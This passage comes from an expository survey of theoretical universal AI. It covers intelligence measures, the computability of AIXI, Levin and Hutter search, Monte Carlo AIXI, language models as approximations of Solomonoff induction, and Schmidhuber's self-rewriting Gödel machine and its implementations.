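In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, one speaker doubts that everything people mean by intelligence comes down to acquiring skills efficiently, but finds it hard to deny that this is one way intelligence shows itself.

Chollet also published a benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in which a system has to work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another and apply it to a new grid. By his own definition, judging a system's intelligence from its score on such a benchmark also requires knowing how much its developers built in and how much practice it had.

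### Scoring the choice of a program

Vanessa Kosoy's *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories* accepts the aim of a universal measure but lists five faults in Υ. It sets no limit on computing, and nothing in the environment can damage or change the agent. Kosoy also objects that the agent's goal concerns its percepts rather than the world itself, and that for some goals a trivially simple agent is the best. Finally, Kosoy argues that because natural selection produced intelligence with limited computing power, it must be possible to measure intelligence with limited computing power too.

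Legg and Hutter answer the last objection with an analogy to randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it contains no regularity of any kind, although nobody can check for every regularity. If they had defined randomness as passing a fixed set of tests, someone could construct an orderly sequence that passes them all. Legg and Hutter would therefore keep the ideal definition of intelligence and look for better tests. Natural selection is also a poor model for the measurement Kosoy has in mind, because it only compared how well animals reproduced where they lived, which is much easier than estimating their performance in all computable environments.

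To address the problem of the indestructible agent, Kosoy builds on work by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring, who treated the agent's program as part of the state of the universe. A programmer chooses that program deliberately, and evolution chooses it in a loose sense. Kosoy therefore scores a program Q by how good a decision it would be to choose Q, so the score depends on which decision theory one accepts.

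*Evidential decision theory* judges a choice by how good the world is likely to be, given that someone made that choice, while *causal decision theory* considers only the choice's effects. Suppose half of all possible worlds have a utility of 1 and the other half a utility of 0. A program Q that does nothing exists in 90% of the good worlds and 10% of the bad ones. Its evidential score is 0.9, because finding Q is a sign of a good world. Its causal score is 0.5, the same as any other program that does nothing. The causal score is more sensible here, since Q has no effect on how good its world is.

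Causal scores rank programs wrongly when something in the world has predicted what the agent will do. Suppose one box contains 1 unit of utility, and a reliable predictor has put 10 units in a second box only if it expects the agent to leave the first box alone. A program that takes only the second box gets 10, and a program that takes both gets 1. Kosoy calculates the causal score by imagining that a "divine intervention" installs the program at a certain moment, whatever happened before. If the predictor has already acted by then, taking both boxes always yields 1 unit more than taking only the second, so the program that ends up with less gets the higher causal score.

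Kosoy's own proposal uses *updateless decision theory*, which roughly recommends the policy that an agent would have wanted to commit to before learning anything about its situation. The proposal compares two estimates of how well things will go, both computed within the same limited time. The first uses the laws of the universe, and the second also uses the fact that the agent's program is Q. This extra information would add nothing if time were unlimited, because the first computation could derive Q from the laws, and there would be no chance to use it if there were almost no time. Kosoy therefore picks the intermediate amount of time at which adding the information raises the estimate most. Q is maximally intelligent if it is the best program to have, given that the universe is of the kind that produces Q.

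Kosoy's idea is interesting but not yet a measure, because Kosoy had no proof that a maximally intelligent program exists and no settled way to score less intelligent ones. The proposal also leaves two of the five faults unsolved, trivial goals and the computing needed for measurement. Kosoy reduces the dependence on the reference machine by assuming that the universe has long behaved according to a detailed physical model. This resembles Hutter's advice to put everything already known in front of the data, and both work only if the reference machine is reasonable to begin with.

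Unlike Υ, this approach can describe an agent that rewrites itself. If the machine running Q can change its own program, the score for choosing Q includes the consequences of every later program Q installs.

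## How much of this theory can a real computer run?

Kosoy's objection that Υ sets no limit on computation also applies to Solomonoff's predictor and AIXI, and no program can run either exactly. But some incomputable quantities are much further from being computable than others, and real computers can run several methods that fall well short of these two ideals.

### Levels of incomputability

Mathematicians sort such quantities into levels called the *arithmetical hierarchy*. The lowest level contains the computable quantities, which a program can calculate to any accuracy with a known margin of error. A quantity is *limit computable* if a program can produce an endless series of estimates that converges to the right value, even if nobody can tell how close the latest estimate is. For example, whether a given program ever stops is limit computable. A second program can run the first, start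 with the answer "no", and change it to "yes" if the first one stops. This answer changes at most once and is eventually right, but a "no" is always provisional. Everything higher up needs a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that immediately determines whether any given program ever stops.

*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) argues that any ideal agent should be limit computable, because otherwise a real machine could not approach it. The table gives the main results. Those for Solomonoff's predictor come from *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015).

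| What a program would have to compute | Level |
|---|---|
| A policy within ε of the best, in a known computable environment | Computable |
| M(x) | Approachable from below, not computable |
| Solomonoff's probability for the next symbol | Limit computable |
| A policy within ε of AIXI's value, finite lifetime | Limit computable |
| The same with an infinite horizon, counting rewards as they arrive | Limit computable |
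| The same with an infinite horizon, under Hutter's original definition | One level higher for some reference machines |

Ties make it harder to choose the exact best action than one whose value is within ε of the best. If two actions have the same value, their estimates may keep switching order, and no finite amount of computing can show that they are equal. An agent that accepts any action within ε of the best avoids this problem.

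An infinite horizon is a problem for Hutter's original definition, which counts rewards only in futures that go on forever. Leike and Hutter give an example in which one action yields a reward of 1 and ends the interaction, while another yields a tiny reward followed by zeros forever. Under the original definition, the agent takes the tiny reward. Leike and Hutter instead count every reward when it arrives, which treats an environment that stops responding as the agent's death. With this change, a limit-computable agent can come within ε of the highest expected reward.

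AIXI is incomputable because of its ability to learn. If a program could compute AIXI's policy, another program could act as an environment that gives a reward of 0 until the agent first departs from that policy and 1 forever afterwards. Lattimore and Hutter use a similar hostile environment in their argument against computable policies. AIXI's mixture would contain this environment, with a weight of 1/1,024, say. AIXI would receive only zeros and learn to expect more of them. Departing from the policy would still be worth at least 1/1,024, because the environment fits the whole history. Once the expected reward from following the policy fell below that, AIXI would have to depart from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

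*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* adds that a version of BayesExp, another exploring agent, is both weakly asymptotically optimal and limit computable. But limit computability is a weak property for practical purposes because it puts no bound on the waiting time.

### Levin search

In 1973 Levin published a search method that does have a time bound. It applies to problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a large number. The method runs all programs side by side and gives each a share of the time proportional to 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits. It stops when a program prints an answer that passes the check.

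The search can divide its time into phases. In phase k, each program of ℓ bits, for ℓ up to k, runs from the start for 2^(k−ℓ) steps. Suppose a 10-bit program factors a certain number in a million steps by trying every divisor, and a 20-bit program uses a better method that needs only 200 steps. The 20-bit program first finishes in phase 28, when it gets 256 steps. The 10-bit program gets about 262,000 steps in that phase and would not finish until phase 30. If no program is the beginning of another, phase k takes at most 2^k steps in total. The search therefore ends within 2^29 steps, or about 540 million, which would take about half a second on a computer that runs a billion steps per second.

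If the clever program had 60 bits, it would not finish until phase 68, after about 19,000 years. The slow program would end the search first, after about two seconds. Levin search can therefore find a short program that is slow or a fairly long one that is fast, but it fails if every fast program is long and every short one is far too slow.

Achille and Soatto (2026), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, state the general bound as

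$$T_U(x)\le 2^{\ell(A)}\,T_A(x)$$

where T_U is the time of the universal search and T_A the time of any program A that solves the problem x. (The phases in the example cost another factor of about 2.6.) The factor in front is the same for every problem that A can solve, but it doubles with each extra bit of A.

Solomonoff saw that experience could reduce this factor, because a program that reuses parts of earlier solutions has a shorter description. If reuse cuts a 60-bit program to 30 bits, the search becomes about a billion times faster. Achille and Soatto prove that the logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up equals the information that past data share with the solution, measured by program length. Learning serves a different purpose here than in prediction, because a solver that can check its answers will eventually find a correct one without any data and learns only to find it sooner.

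Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* put this kind of reuse into practice. His system solves a series of tasks and stores every program that works. On a new task, it spends half its time on continuations of its latest successful program and the other half on fresh programs, which may also call or copy the stored code. It first learned to print n copies of one symbol followed by n copies of another. It then used that code to find a program that solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, for up to 30 disks. The solution for 30 disks takes over a billion moves, but a short recursive program generates them all. Schmidhuber had supplied the programming language, including instructions for moving disks, so some of the relevant knowledge was built in.

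### Hutter's search and AIXItl

Hutter found a way to remove the enormous factor, at the price of enormous additive terms. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* describes a program that searches through proofs. It spends 10% of its time looking for proofs that some program p always solves the problem and never takes longer than a bound t_p. Another 10% goes to calculating these bounds for the input x, to find out which program promises to be fastest. The remaining 80% goes to running the best program so far. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) gives the total time as

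$$5\,t_p(x)+d_p\,\mathrm{time}_{t_p}(x)+c_p$$

where the middle term contains the time needed to calculate the bound t_p(x). The factor of 5 arises because restarts can quadruple the running time and the program gets only 80% of the computer. The numbers d and c depend on p but not on the input, so for large enough inputs the first term usually dominates.

In practice the inputs are never large enough. The constant c includes the time to find the proof, which grows roughly as 2 to the power of the proof's length. A 1,000-bit proof fills about two lines of print, and 2^1000 has 302 digits. The constant d grows the same way with the combined length of the program and its time bound.

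The guarantee also covers only programs for which a proof exists. Hutter could not have promised the fastest program for every problem, because Blum's speed-up theorem shows that some problems have no fastest program, only an endless series of faster and longer ones. His result also implies that the fastest program for a problem is among the shortest that provably solve it. This is because his search program has a fixed length, so adding it to the problem's shortest specification gives a program that is short and, apart from the factor of 5 and the extra terms, as fast as any. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine also searches for proofs, but they concern changes to its own code.

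AIXItl, Hutter's bounded version of AIXI, considers all policy programs of up to l bits that need at most t steps per cycle. Each program prints an action and an estimate of its future reward, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate. Without a check, AIXItl would always follow a program that printed the maximum estimate, so it first searches for proofs and keeps only programs that provably never overestimate their reward. Hutter showed that AIXItl does at least as well as any other agent that stays within the same limits and has such a proof for its estimates.

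After this preparation, AIXItl needs on the order of t × 2^l steps per cycle. If l is 100, the longest program allowed is 100 bits, which is about the space a twelve-letter word takes up. With that limit and t at 1,000, one action takes about 10³³ steps, or 40 million years on a machine that runs 10¹⁸ steps per second.

### The Speed Prior

Schmidhuber's Speed Prior, from 2002, applies Levin's idea to prediction. Unlike Solomonoff's M, it gives less weight to programs that run longer. Coin tosses first set a time budget, which is 2^i steps with probability 2^−i. Further tosses supply the program, and each bit the program reads halves the budget. A program of ℓ bits that prints x in t steps therefore contributes about 2^(−2ℓ)/t. A 12-bit program that takes 8 steps gets eight times the weight of a 10-bit program that takes 1,024 steps. Under M, the 10-bit program gets four times the weight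 of the 12-bit one.

The Speed Prior is computable because budgets above 2^i steps have a total probability of only 2^−i, so a computer can ignore them and still state its margin of error. But the computation is very slow. After 100 tosses of a fair coin, a typical sequence has a probability of roughly 2^−100 or less. A reliable prediction needs a margin of error smaller than that, so the computer has to consider budgets of about 2^100 steps.

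### Monte Carlo AIXI

All these methods keep the full range of programs, which makes them slow. Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues gave up most of that range and in 2011 published an agent that ran on an ordinary computer. Their agent, Monte Carlo AIXI (the MC-AIXI in Legg and Veness's test), replaces the universal mixture with *context-tree weighting* and samples possible futures at random instead of examining them all.

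A context tree predicts the next bit from the last few bits. One tree may use no earlier bits, another may use only the last bit, and a third may use bits further back only if the last bit was a 1. For each context, the tree counts how often 0 and 1 have followed it. If these counts are *a* and *b*, the tree gives the next bit a probability of (*a* + ½)/(*a* + *b* + 1) of being 0.

Suppose the sequence starts with a 1 and continues 01010101. The tree that ignores the past counts four 0s and four 1s in the continuation, so it gives the next bit a probability of 1/2 of being 0. A 0 followed each of the four earlier 1s, so the tree that uses the last bit makes that probability 0.9. This second tree also assigned the whole continuation 70 times the probability that the first tree did. If both trees started with equal weights, the mixture now predicts a 0 with a probability of about 0.89.

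Contexts of up to five bits allow 458,330 trees. The method averages over all of them exactly, yet updates only six nodes for each new bit. It gives smaller trees more initial weight to imitate the universal prior. For an agent, the contexts include its past actions, but the trees predict only the bits of its percepts.

Even with such a model, the agent cannot examine every possible future. With four actions and 16 percepts, there are 64 possible combinations in each cycle and about 69 billion possible futures over six cycles. *Monte Carlo tree search* instead simulates a few hundred or a few thousand futures, with percepts drawn from the model. It favors actions that have done well in earlier simulations, but gives a bonus to those it has rarely tried. At the end, the agent takes the action with the highest average reward.

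Veness and colleagues tried the agent on small mazes, noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker and a version of Pac-Man in which the agent sees only its surroundings. The agent did not know the rules of any of them. One opponent at rock-paper-scissors played at random, except that it always repeated rock after winning with it. The best strategy is to play scissors in the random rounds and, after losing to rock, which happens a third of the time, play paper to win the next round. The random rounds average zero points, and on average three of them lead to a certain win in the fourth, so the strategy earns 0.25 points per round.

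The agent came close to the best possible average reward in most of the small tasks. In Pac-Man, it learned to find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts when a power pill made them harmless. It also depended on help that AIXI does not need in theory. Veness and colleagues set the tree depth and look-ahead length separately for each task, and had the agent take random actions early on to make it explore.

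The results showed that AIXI's combination of mixture and planning works on a small scale. They are weak evidence about AIXI itself, because context trees cannot represent most programs. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) notes that context-tree weighting is universal only for sources in which the next symbol depends on a limited number of earlier ones. A tree of depth 20 can't learn a rule that depends on what happened 100 bits ago. Monte Carlo AIXI is now mainly of historical interest, and Hutter and several of his colleagues have since turned to neural networks to approximate the mixture.

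### Networks trained on random programs

Although the mixture M is incomputable, a computer can draw samples from it by running random programs and recording their output. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks to predict such sequences symbol by symbol. If three quarters of the sampled sequences that begin with 0101 continue with a 0, a network minimises its average loss by giving 0 a probability of 3/4, which is also M's prediction. A network that reached the lowest possible loss would therefore reproduce M's predictions without calculating any program's length or explicitly applying Bayes' rule.

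Some random programs run forever, so Grau-Moya and colleagues stopped each one after 1,000 steps or 256 output symbols. Their language was a variant of BF with seven instructions and 17 output symbols. The theory allows sampling methods other than fair coin tosses, as long as every program has a nonzero probability. A better sampler produced 137 times as many interesting programs.

Their networks included Transformers, the design behind current language models, and LSTMs, an older design that Schmidhuber co-invented. Each network was trained on 64 million sequences, and larger networks predicted better. All of them beat a benchmark based on the programs that had produced the test sequences, which the networks were never given. Grau-Moya and colleagues call this benchmark loose, so beating it is less impressive than it sounds. Nobody can compute the ideal predictor's loss, so nobody knows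 how far from it the networks were.

The comparison is clearer for sources where context-tree weighting is the exact Bayesian solution. Large Transformers and LSTMs trained on such data matched it almost perfectly, but only on sequences of 256 symbols, the length used in training. On sequences of 1,024 symbols, Transformers failed badly and LSTMs got somewhat worse, while context-tree weighting works at any length.

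Networks trained on random programs also did somewhat better than chance on tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings. Achille and Soatto conclude that data from the universal prior contain nothing to learn, but the two results are probably compatible. Their solver already has a universal machine built in, while a new network has to discover from the data what programs can do.

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, studied how much a small error in imitating the mixture can increase a network's prediction error. They measure the imitation error by η, the network's total excess loss in bits on training data. The extra squared prediction error is at most about 0.7 × η when averaged over environments, weighted as in the training data. But in a single environment μ with prior weight w, it can be as large as a constant times η/w.

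They prove that the second bound is tight with a simple construction. Suppose a sequence's opening has a probability of 2^−20 under the mixture, about one in a million. After that opening, the predictor gives each symbol a probability of 1/2, and everywhere else it copies the mixture exactly. Each bad prediction adds at most one bit of loss, but only about one training sequence in a million has this opening. With η at 0.01 bits, the predictor can therefore make 10,485 bad predictions in a row. In the environment that always produces this opening, the squared errors add up to about 2,600, whereas the ideal predictor's bound for a 20-bit source is about 6.9.

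This construction is artificial, and a trained network may make its errors elsewhere. Li and Teng also used AI tools to develop and draft all their proofs, which they then checked. But the result shows a weakness in arguments from average performance. Solomonoff's guarantee holds in every computable environment, and a network can lose it in rare environments while its average score barely changes. Li and Teng suggest putting more of the rare cases into the training data, which requires knowing in advance which ones matter.

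### What follows for language models

Developers train language models to predict the next piece of text with the same loss, so several researchers regard them as approximations of Solomonoff's predictor. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) make the most careful case for this view in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*. Any predictor can be used to compress files by giving likely symbols short codes. Delétang and colleagues used a language model with 70 billion parameters, trained only on text, to compress images and recorded speech. It reduced the images to 48% of their size, compared with 62% for PNG, and the speech to 21%, compared with 30% for FLAC. A Transformer with only 3.2 million parameters compressed text well but more than doubled the size of the images.

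The large model must therefore have learned some regularities that are not specific to text, but this falls well short of universality. If the model counts as part of the compressed file, that file is about 140 times as large as the original gigabyte of data. Genewein and colleagues also cite tests by Falck and colleagues in which leading language models systematically violated a condition that every Bayesian predictor meets on data whose order doesn't matter. They attribute the violations to the gap between real networks and the ideal, which they expect never to close.

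Wan and Mei go further in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025). They turn a language model into a set of programs that reproduce given texts and define an approximate prior from these programs. This prior never exceeds M(x), because the set leaves out some programs. But the same is true of any set of programs, even a single one, so the inequality cannot show that the approximation is good. According to *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026), they also found that models improve more from extra training on examples they had predicted badly than on those predicted well. This fits the Bayesian picture, but most methods that learn from their errors would probably give the same result.

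*Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) states that there is no general mathematical equivalence between Transformers and Solomonoff induction. The title of *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) is more direct. On the evidence so far, networks can learn Bayesian prediction for the families of sources they were trained on, and sometimes for others. Neither Solomonoff's error bound nor his guarantee for sources unlike the training data applies to these networks.

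Even a perfect predictor would be only half of AIXI, which must also choose actions. Suppose a model learns from records of people opening doors by typing codes they know, so the door always opens in the records. If the model acts by predicting what comes next, it may type a random code and then conclude that the door is about to open. It has mistakenly treated its own action as evidence about the world, which Genewein and colleagues call a causal delusion. They also describe tests in which language models could explain perfect play in noughts and crosses but still played badly. Those models are no longer current, but causal delusions result from how a model is trained, so making the model larger does not by itself remove them.

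Planning, at least, can be learned to some extent. Ruoss and colleagues trained a Transformer on 530 million chess positions that the program Stockfish had evaluated. The Transformer reached a tournament rating of about 2,300 without looking ahead move by move, while Stockfish with 50 milliseconds per move reached about 2,700.

Elliot Catt and colleagues developed this idea into Self-AIXI, a universal agent. It keeps AIXI's mixture over environments and adds a second mixture, over policies, which it uses to predict its own future actions. For each possible action, it estimates how much reward would follow if it then behaved as predicted, and it takes the action with the highest estimate. Its choices become data for the second mixture, so it gradually learns the results of planning that AIXI would have to redo each time. Genewein and colleagues report a proof that the value of its policy approaches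 the value of AIXI's. The proof measures both values with the agent's own mixture over environments, so a dogmatic prior could mislead Self-AIXI just as it misleads AIXI. Both mixtures are still incomputable if they range over all programs.

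## When is a machine justified in rewriting its own code?

Self-AIXI learns to predict its own choices, but it can't change the rule by which it chooses. Hutter's search program and AIXItl also can't change their proof searches, which stay as a programmer wrote them. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may replace any of its own software, including the part that decides on replacements. It makes a replacement only after proving that doing so raises its expected utility. Schmidhuber named the design after Kurt Gödel, the logician who in 1931 constructed a mathematical formula that refers to its own unprovability.

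### The parts of the machine

A Gödel machine runs on an ordinary computer, whose memory is a string of bits that changes from one time step to the next. Its software starts with two parts that share the computer's time. The *solver* deals with the environment and can be any existing learning program, even a poor one. The *proof searcher* looks for improvements to the software. The machine's utility is normally the total reward it can expect from the present until the end of its life at time T:

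$$u(s,Env)=\mathbf{E}_{\mu}\left[\sum_{\tau=\text{now}}^{T} r(\tau)\;\Big|\;s,Env\right]$$

Here s is the content of the memory, Env is the state of the environment and r(τ) is the reward at time τ. The expected value depends on the environment's probabilities μ, and the designer may know only that these belong to some set. A designer could also choose a different utility, such as the worst-case reward. Computing uses up part of the machine's life, so u accounts for the time spent computing, which AIXI ignores.

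The software also contains the axioms from which the searcher builds its proofs. There are six kinds.

| Subject of the axioms | Example |
|---|---|
| Hardware | The pointer to the next instruction goes up by one unless the program jumps |
| Rewards and costs | The total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1 |
| Environment | Some computer program generates the environment, and slow programs are unlikely |
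| Uncertainty and strings | The usual rules of arithmetic and probability |
| Initial state | Bits 7 to 9 of the memory were 010 at the first step |
| Utility | The formula for u |

The axioms about the initial state have to describe the software that contains them, which looks circular. A program can't contain a complete copy of itself, because the copy would have to be shorter than the whole program. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) explains the standard solution. The program stores a template of its own text with a gap in it, then fills the gap with the template itself. Programmers call a program that prints its own source code this way a *quine*.

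Hutter's methods go through all proofs in order of length. Schmidhuber's searcher instead tries *proof techniques*, which are programs that write proofs, because a short program can write a long proof. A proof technique has six special instructions, which add an axiom to the proof, apply a rule of inference to earlier theorems, delete a theorem to free memory, record part of the current memory as a theorem, propose a new program, and check whether the proof has reached its goal. None of these instructions can add an incorrect step, so the machine doesn't need to verify the finished proof separately.

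The recording instruction lets the machine use its observations and the results of its own computations, since running a program is sometimes the fastest way to find out what it does. Reading takes time, so if a technique calls the instruction at step 7,770,000, the resulting theorem might be that bits 6 to 9 were 1001 at step 7,775,555. The instruction has no effect on parts of the memory that would change while it reads them.

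### The target theorem

The searcher tries to prove a *target theorem*, which compares two futures. In one, the machine hands control to the proposed program at a time t₁. In the other, it carries on with its present software. One bit of memory, the switchbit, determines which of these happens:

$$u\bigl[s(t_1)\oplus(\text{switchbit}=1),\,Env(t_1)\bigr]\;>\;u\bigl[s(t_1)\oplus(\text{switchbit}=0),\,Env(t_1)\bigr]$$

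The symbol ⊕ means that the memory is as it would be at t₁ except for the stated value of the switchbit. If the searcher proves the inequality early enough, the machine sets the bit to 1, waits until t₁ has passed and starts the new program. That program can rewrite everything except a few parts reserved for the hardware, such as the clock. The theorem has to name a time because checking a proof also takes time, and the comparison should apply to the moment when the machine switches.

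A machine that keeps its current code also keeps searching, so the right-hand side includes every rewrite it would later find and carry out. Schmidhuber's *global optimality theorem* follows almost directly. If the inequality is true, switching now has a higher expected utility than waiting for the searcher to propose something else. The machine therefore won't accept a small improvement that would prevent a larger one later, provided its own search would have found the larger one.

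The result is optimal relative to the axioms and searcher the machine already has, which is a weaker claim than "global" would normally imply. A far better program may exist, but it does not affect the comparison if the searcher would not have found it in time.

Designers of learning programs often add a second program that adjusts the first, and must then decide what should improve the second. The Gödel machine doesn't need such a *meta-level*. Its searcher is part of the software that it can rewrite, and the left-hand side of the inequality includes all the consequences of a rewrite, including its effect on later rewrites. A proof that a new searcher is worth installing therefore also covers the changes that searcher will lead to.

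Michael Zhang, a doctoral student at Toronto, wrote that assuming a searcher with such abilities "almost feels like cheating", because building it must be as hard as building a general AI. But the searcher is a simple program, and it only has to establish which of two utilities is greater, without calculating either. He is right that the difficulty lies with the searcher, because it is hard to get it to find a useful proof in a reasonable time.

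Schmidhuber's theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but it needs the stronger assumption that whatever the searcher proves about utility is true. Suppose one axiom is that a certain lever gives a reward of 1 for every press, but the lever is broken. This axiom need not contradict the others, so the machine may validly deduce that it should keep pressing the lever for the rest of its life. Because of Löb's theorem, the machine can't simply prove that whatever it proves about utility is true, and the same difficulty affects its proofs about programs that will themselves rely on proofs.

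### One rewrite and its price

Suppose a machine runs for a million seconds, or about 12 days, at a billion steps per second. It divides its time equally between its solver and its searcher. It receives a reward of 1 for each task it completes, and at first it completes one every 20 seconds.

The searcher uses a version of Levin search, which gives each proof technique time in proportion to its probability. If the language has 16 equally likely instructions, a particular technique of nine instructions has a probability of about 1 in 69 billion. If this technique needs 1,000 steps to prove a target theorem, the search can take up to 2^47 steps, or about 281,000 seconds using half of the computer's time. A technique with one more instruction could take 16 times as long, which is more than four times the machine's lifetime.

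In this case, the searcher finds the proof after 280,000 seconds. The new program has a faster subroutine that lets the solver complete a task every 10 seconds, and it leaves the searcher unchanged. Installing it takes 100 seconds, during which nothing else runs. In the remaining 720,000 seconds, the machine would complete 71,990 tasks if it installed the new program and 36,000 if it kept the old one.

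But the target theorem compares switching now with carrying on and perhaps switching later, not with never switching. If the machine carried on, it might find the same program again 1,000 seconds later, and would then complete 71,940 tasks. Switching now therefore gains only 50 tasks, but that is enough to justify it.

The machine should wait if its search is about to find something much better. Suppose the search would soon find a program that completes a task every second. Installing the faster subroutine first would delay that program by 100 seconds, so 100 tasks would be lost, and the subroutine would need 2,000 seconds to make up for them. The searcher therefore has to prove, roughly, that nothing so good will appear within 2,000 seconds. Simulating its own search would take about as long as the search itself, so it needs a more general argument. The proof is much easier if the installation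 takes a millisecond, because the subroutine then makes up for the delay within a fiftieth of a second. Schmidhuber assumes negligible installation time in his own example, a rewrite that doubles the speed of part of the searcher.

Deleting the searcher would also double the solver's speed by giving it the whole computer. If we ignore installation time, the machine would then complete 72,000 tasks in the remaining time. If the searcher needed another 200,000 seconds to find a program that completes a task every 5 seconds, the machine would complete 114,000 tasks by keeping it, and deletion would be a mistake. If the searcher needed 600,000 seconds, the machine would complete only 54,000 tasks by keeping it, and deletion would be better.

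Schmidhuber expected that in many cases a machine would keep its searcher and only speed up parts of it, and that the benefit of a limited rewrite would often be easier to prove. In his example, it is 8 p.m., the agent's fridge is empty and the shops close at 8:30. The agent can show that it should leave at once, even though it has not worked out the best route or planned the next day.

Other rewrites might change how the solver and searcher share their time, or make the solver carry out experiments. A machine with a 100-year lifetime might prove that it should spend ten of those years building faster hardware. It may change its utility function, but only if the change is better according to its current one. If the greatest reward comes from repeating one simple action as fast as possible, the machine may delete most of its software, including the searcher.

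### Useful changes without a proof

Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A rewrite may therefore be useful even though the machine cannot prove it, and the machine then has to ignore the rewrite. Zhang and colleagues derive a related limit from Rice's theorem, which concerns what programs can determine about other programs. No program can decide, for every possible successor, whether that successor reaches a given level of performance.

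This doesn't prevent proofs about particular successors. Schmidhuber also points out that Rice's theorem concerns infinite classes of functions, while a real machine deals with a limited number of events in its lifetime. He is less convincing when he argues that humans can't do much either if a rewrite's usefulness has no proof. People adopt many improvements, from medicines to learning algorithms, because they did well in trials.

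A Gödel machine can learn from trials too, since it can turn observations into theorems and its axioms include probability theory. It doesn't need to be certain that a rewrite will work, but it must prove what the trials imply about its expected utility for the rest of its life, which requires environment axioms that connect the past with the future. The result depends on those axioms. If they contained a dogmatic prior like the one Leike and Hutter constructed for AIXI, the machine might prove that it should never explore.

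The hardware axioms can also be wrong, because physical computers sometimes make errors. Schmidhuber proposed including the probability of such errors in the axioms, so that every theorem holds only with some probability. He thought this might be the most realistic version of the machine, but worked out only the error-free version in detail.

Finally, the search may never make up for the time it takes. If the searcher in the example finds no proof, the machine completes 50,000 tasks in its life, whereas the solver alone could have completed 100,000. The theory does not show beforehand that the search is worth half of the machine's time. The designer has to decide this, and the machine can correct the decision only if it finds a proof.

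### Comparison with AIXItl

AIXItl also relies on proofs, but it searches for them only before it starts to act. Examining all proofs of up to L bits takes on the order of L × 2^L steps, or about 10³² if L is 100. In every cycle after that, AIXItl runs all the policy programs that passed this proof check. It does this even if one program always turns out to be the best, because nothing it experiences can change its procedure.

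Schmidhuber suggested that a Gödel machine could use AIXItl as its first solver. Suppose the environment gives a reward for each press of a lever, and the axioms allow a short proof of this. The machine could then prove that it should break off AIXItl's long preparation and start pressing the lever. AIXItl would finish the preparation first, since its guarantee excludes that time. Hutter's search program also wastes time, because it looks for programs that provably solve a problem for every input when the user may need the answer for only one. A Gödel machine can avoid this because it needs to prove only what matters for its own utility.

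Levin search and Hutter's methods can be slower than necessary by constants that, according to Schmidhuber, are typically far larger than 10^1000. A Gödel machine may start with similar constants, but it can remove them if it proves that doing so is worthwhile. This advantage depends on finding a proof early. Until then, the machine is no better than its initial software, and its search time grows exponentially with the length of the proof technique it needs.

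### Keeping the changes that success followed

Schmidhuber had already built learners that changed themselves without proofs. His 1994 technical report, *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies*, describes a system that chooses its actions according to adjustable probabilities. Some of these actions change the probabilities, so the system can also change how it makes later changes. A method he called the *success-story algorithm* determines which changes are kept.

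At moments the learner influences, the algorithm compares the average reward per step since each surviving change. Each average must be higher than the average since the previous surviving change or, for the earliest change, the average over the learner's whole life. The algorithm undoes recent changes until the remaining ones meet this condition. The averages count all time, including time spent learning.

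Suppose a learner has earned 100 rewards in 1,000 steps, or 0.1 per step. It made change A at step 400, when it had 20 rewards, and change B at step 700, when it had 65. Since A it has earned 80 rewards in 600 steps, or about 0.13 per step. Since B it has earned 35 in 300 steps, or about 0.12. The algorithm therefore undoes B and keeps A. If the rate since B had been 0.2, A would have received some of the credit, which is reasonable if A had made B possible.

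Schmidhuber reports that learners of this kind solved a complex task in an environment they could only partly observe, with far more possible states than most such environments in the literature. The method takes little computation and can undo changes, but it can't determine whether a change caused the success that followed. If the environment becomes easier, useless changes survive, because the method doesn't measure how the learner would have done without them. The Gödel machine's target theorem compares making a change with not making it, before the machine makes the change. If the axioms are wrong, however, nothing guarantees that the machine can reverse the change.

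### What Steunebrink and Schmidhuber built

Bas Steunebrink, a postdoctoral researcher in Schmidhuber's group, worked on implementing the Gödel machine in software. He and Schmidhuber published *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* in 2011 and *Towards an Actual Gödel Machine Implementation* in 2012. In *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), Muehlhauser interviewed him about what existed by then and what was still missing.

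Steunebrink had built a programming system called Sleight. It translates programs from the language Scheme into its own code and runs them on a *virtual machine*, a computer simulated in software. A running program can read and change its own code, its variables and the record of what it is in the middle of doing. It can do the same to other programs running beside it, so Sleight can run a solver, a searcher and a scheduler that divides the time between them. A program can easily cripple itself this way, but Steunebrink said it could not crash the virtual machine.

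Sleight divides its work into very small blocks and can interrupt a program between any two of them. On a desktop computer, this gave a program about 50 million opportunities per second to inspect itself. Steunebrink contrasted this with a machine that could change anything about itself, but only at two o'clock every night.

Steunebrink also had to avoid an endless regress, because a Gödel machine's axioms have to describe completely how its programs run. In some older systems, each program runs on an interpreter that it can inspect, this interpreter runs on another one, and so on in a "reflective tower". If the tower never ends, no finite description explains what the whole machine does. Sleight instead has a single interpreter and a stack of its saved states, an idea that Steunebrink took from earlier languages. He called the result a "reflective bungalow".

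Sleight let programs rewrite themselves, but it still lacked the axioms they would need to prove that they should. In October 2013 Steunebrink was still working on how to write the rules of Sleight into a program that Sleight itself runs. It was also unclear how well existing theorem provers would cope, because they normally reason about data that stays the same while they work, and here they would have to prove statements about running code that includes the prover.

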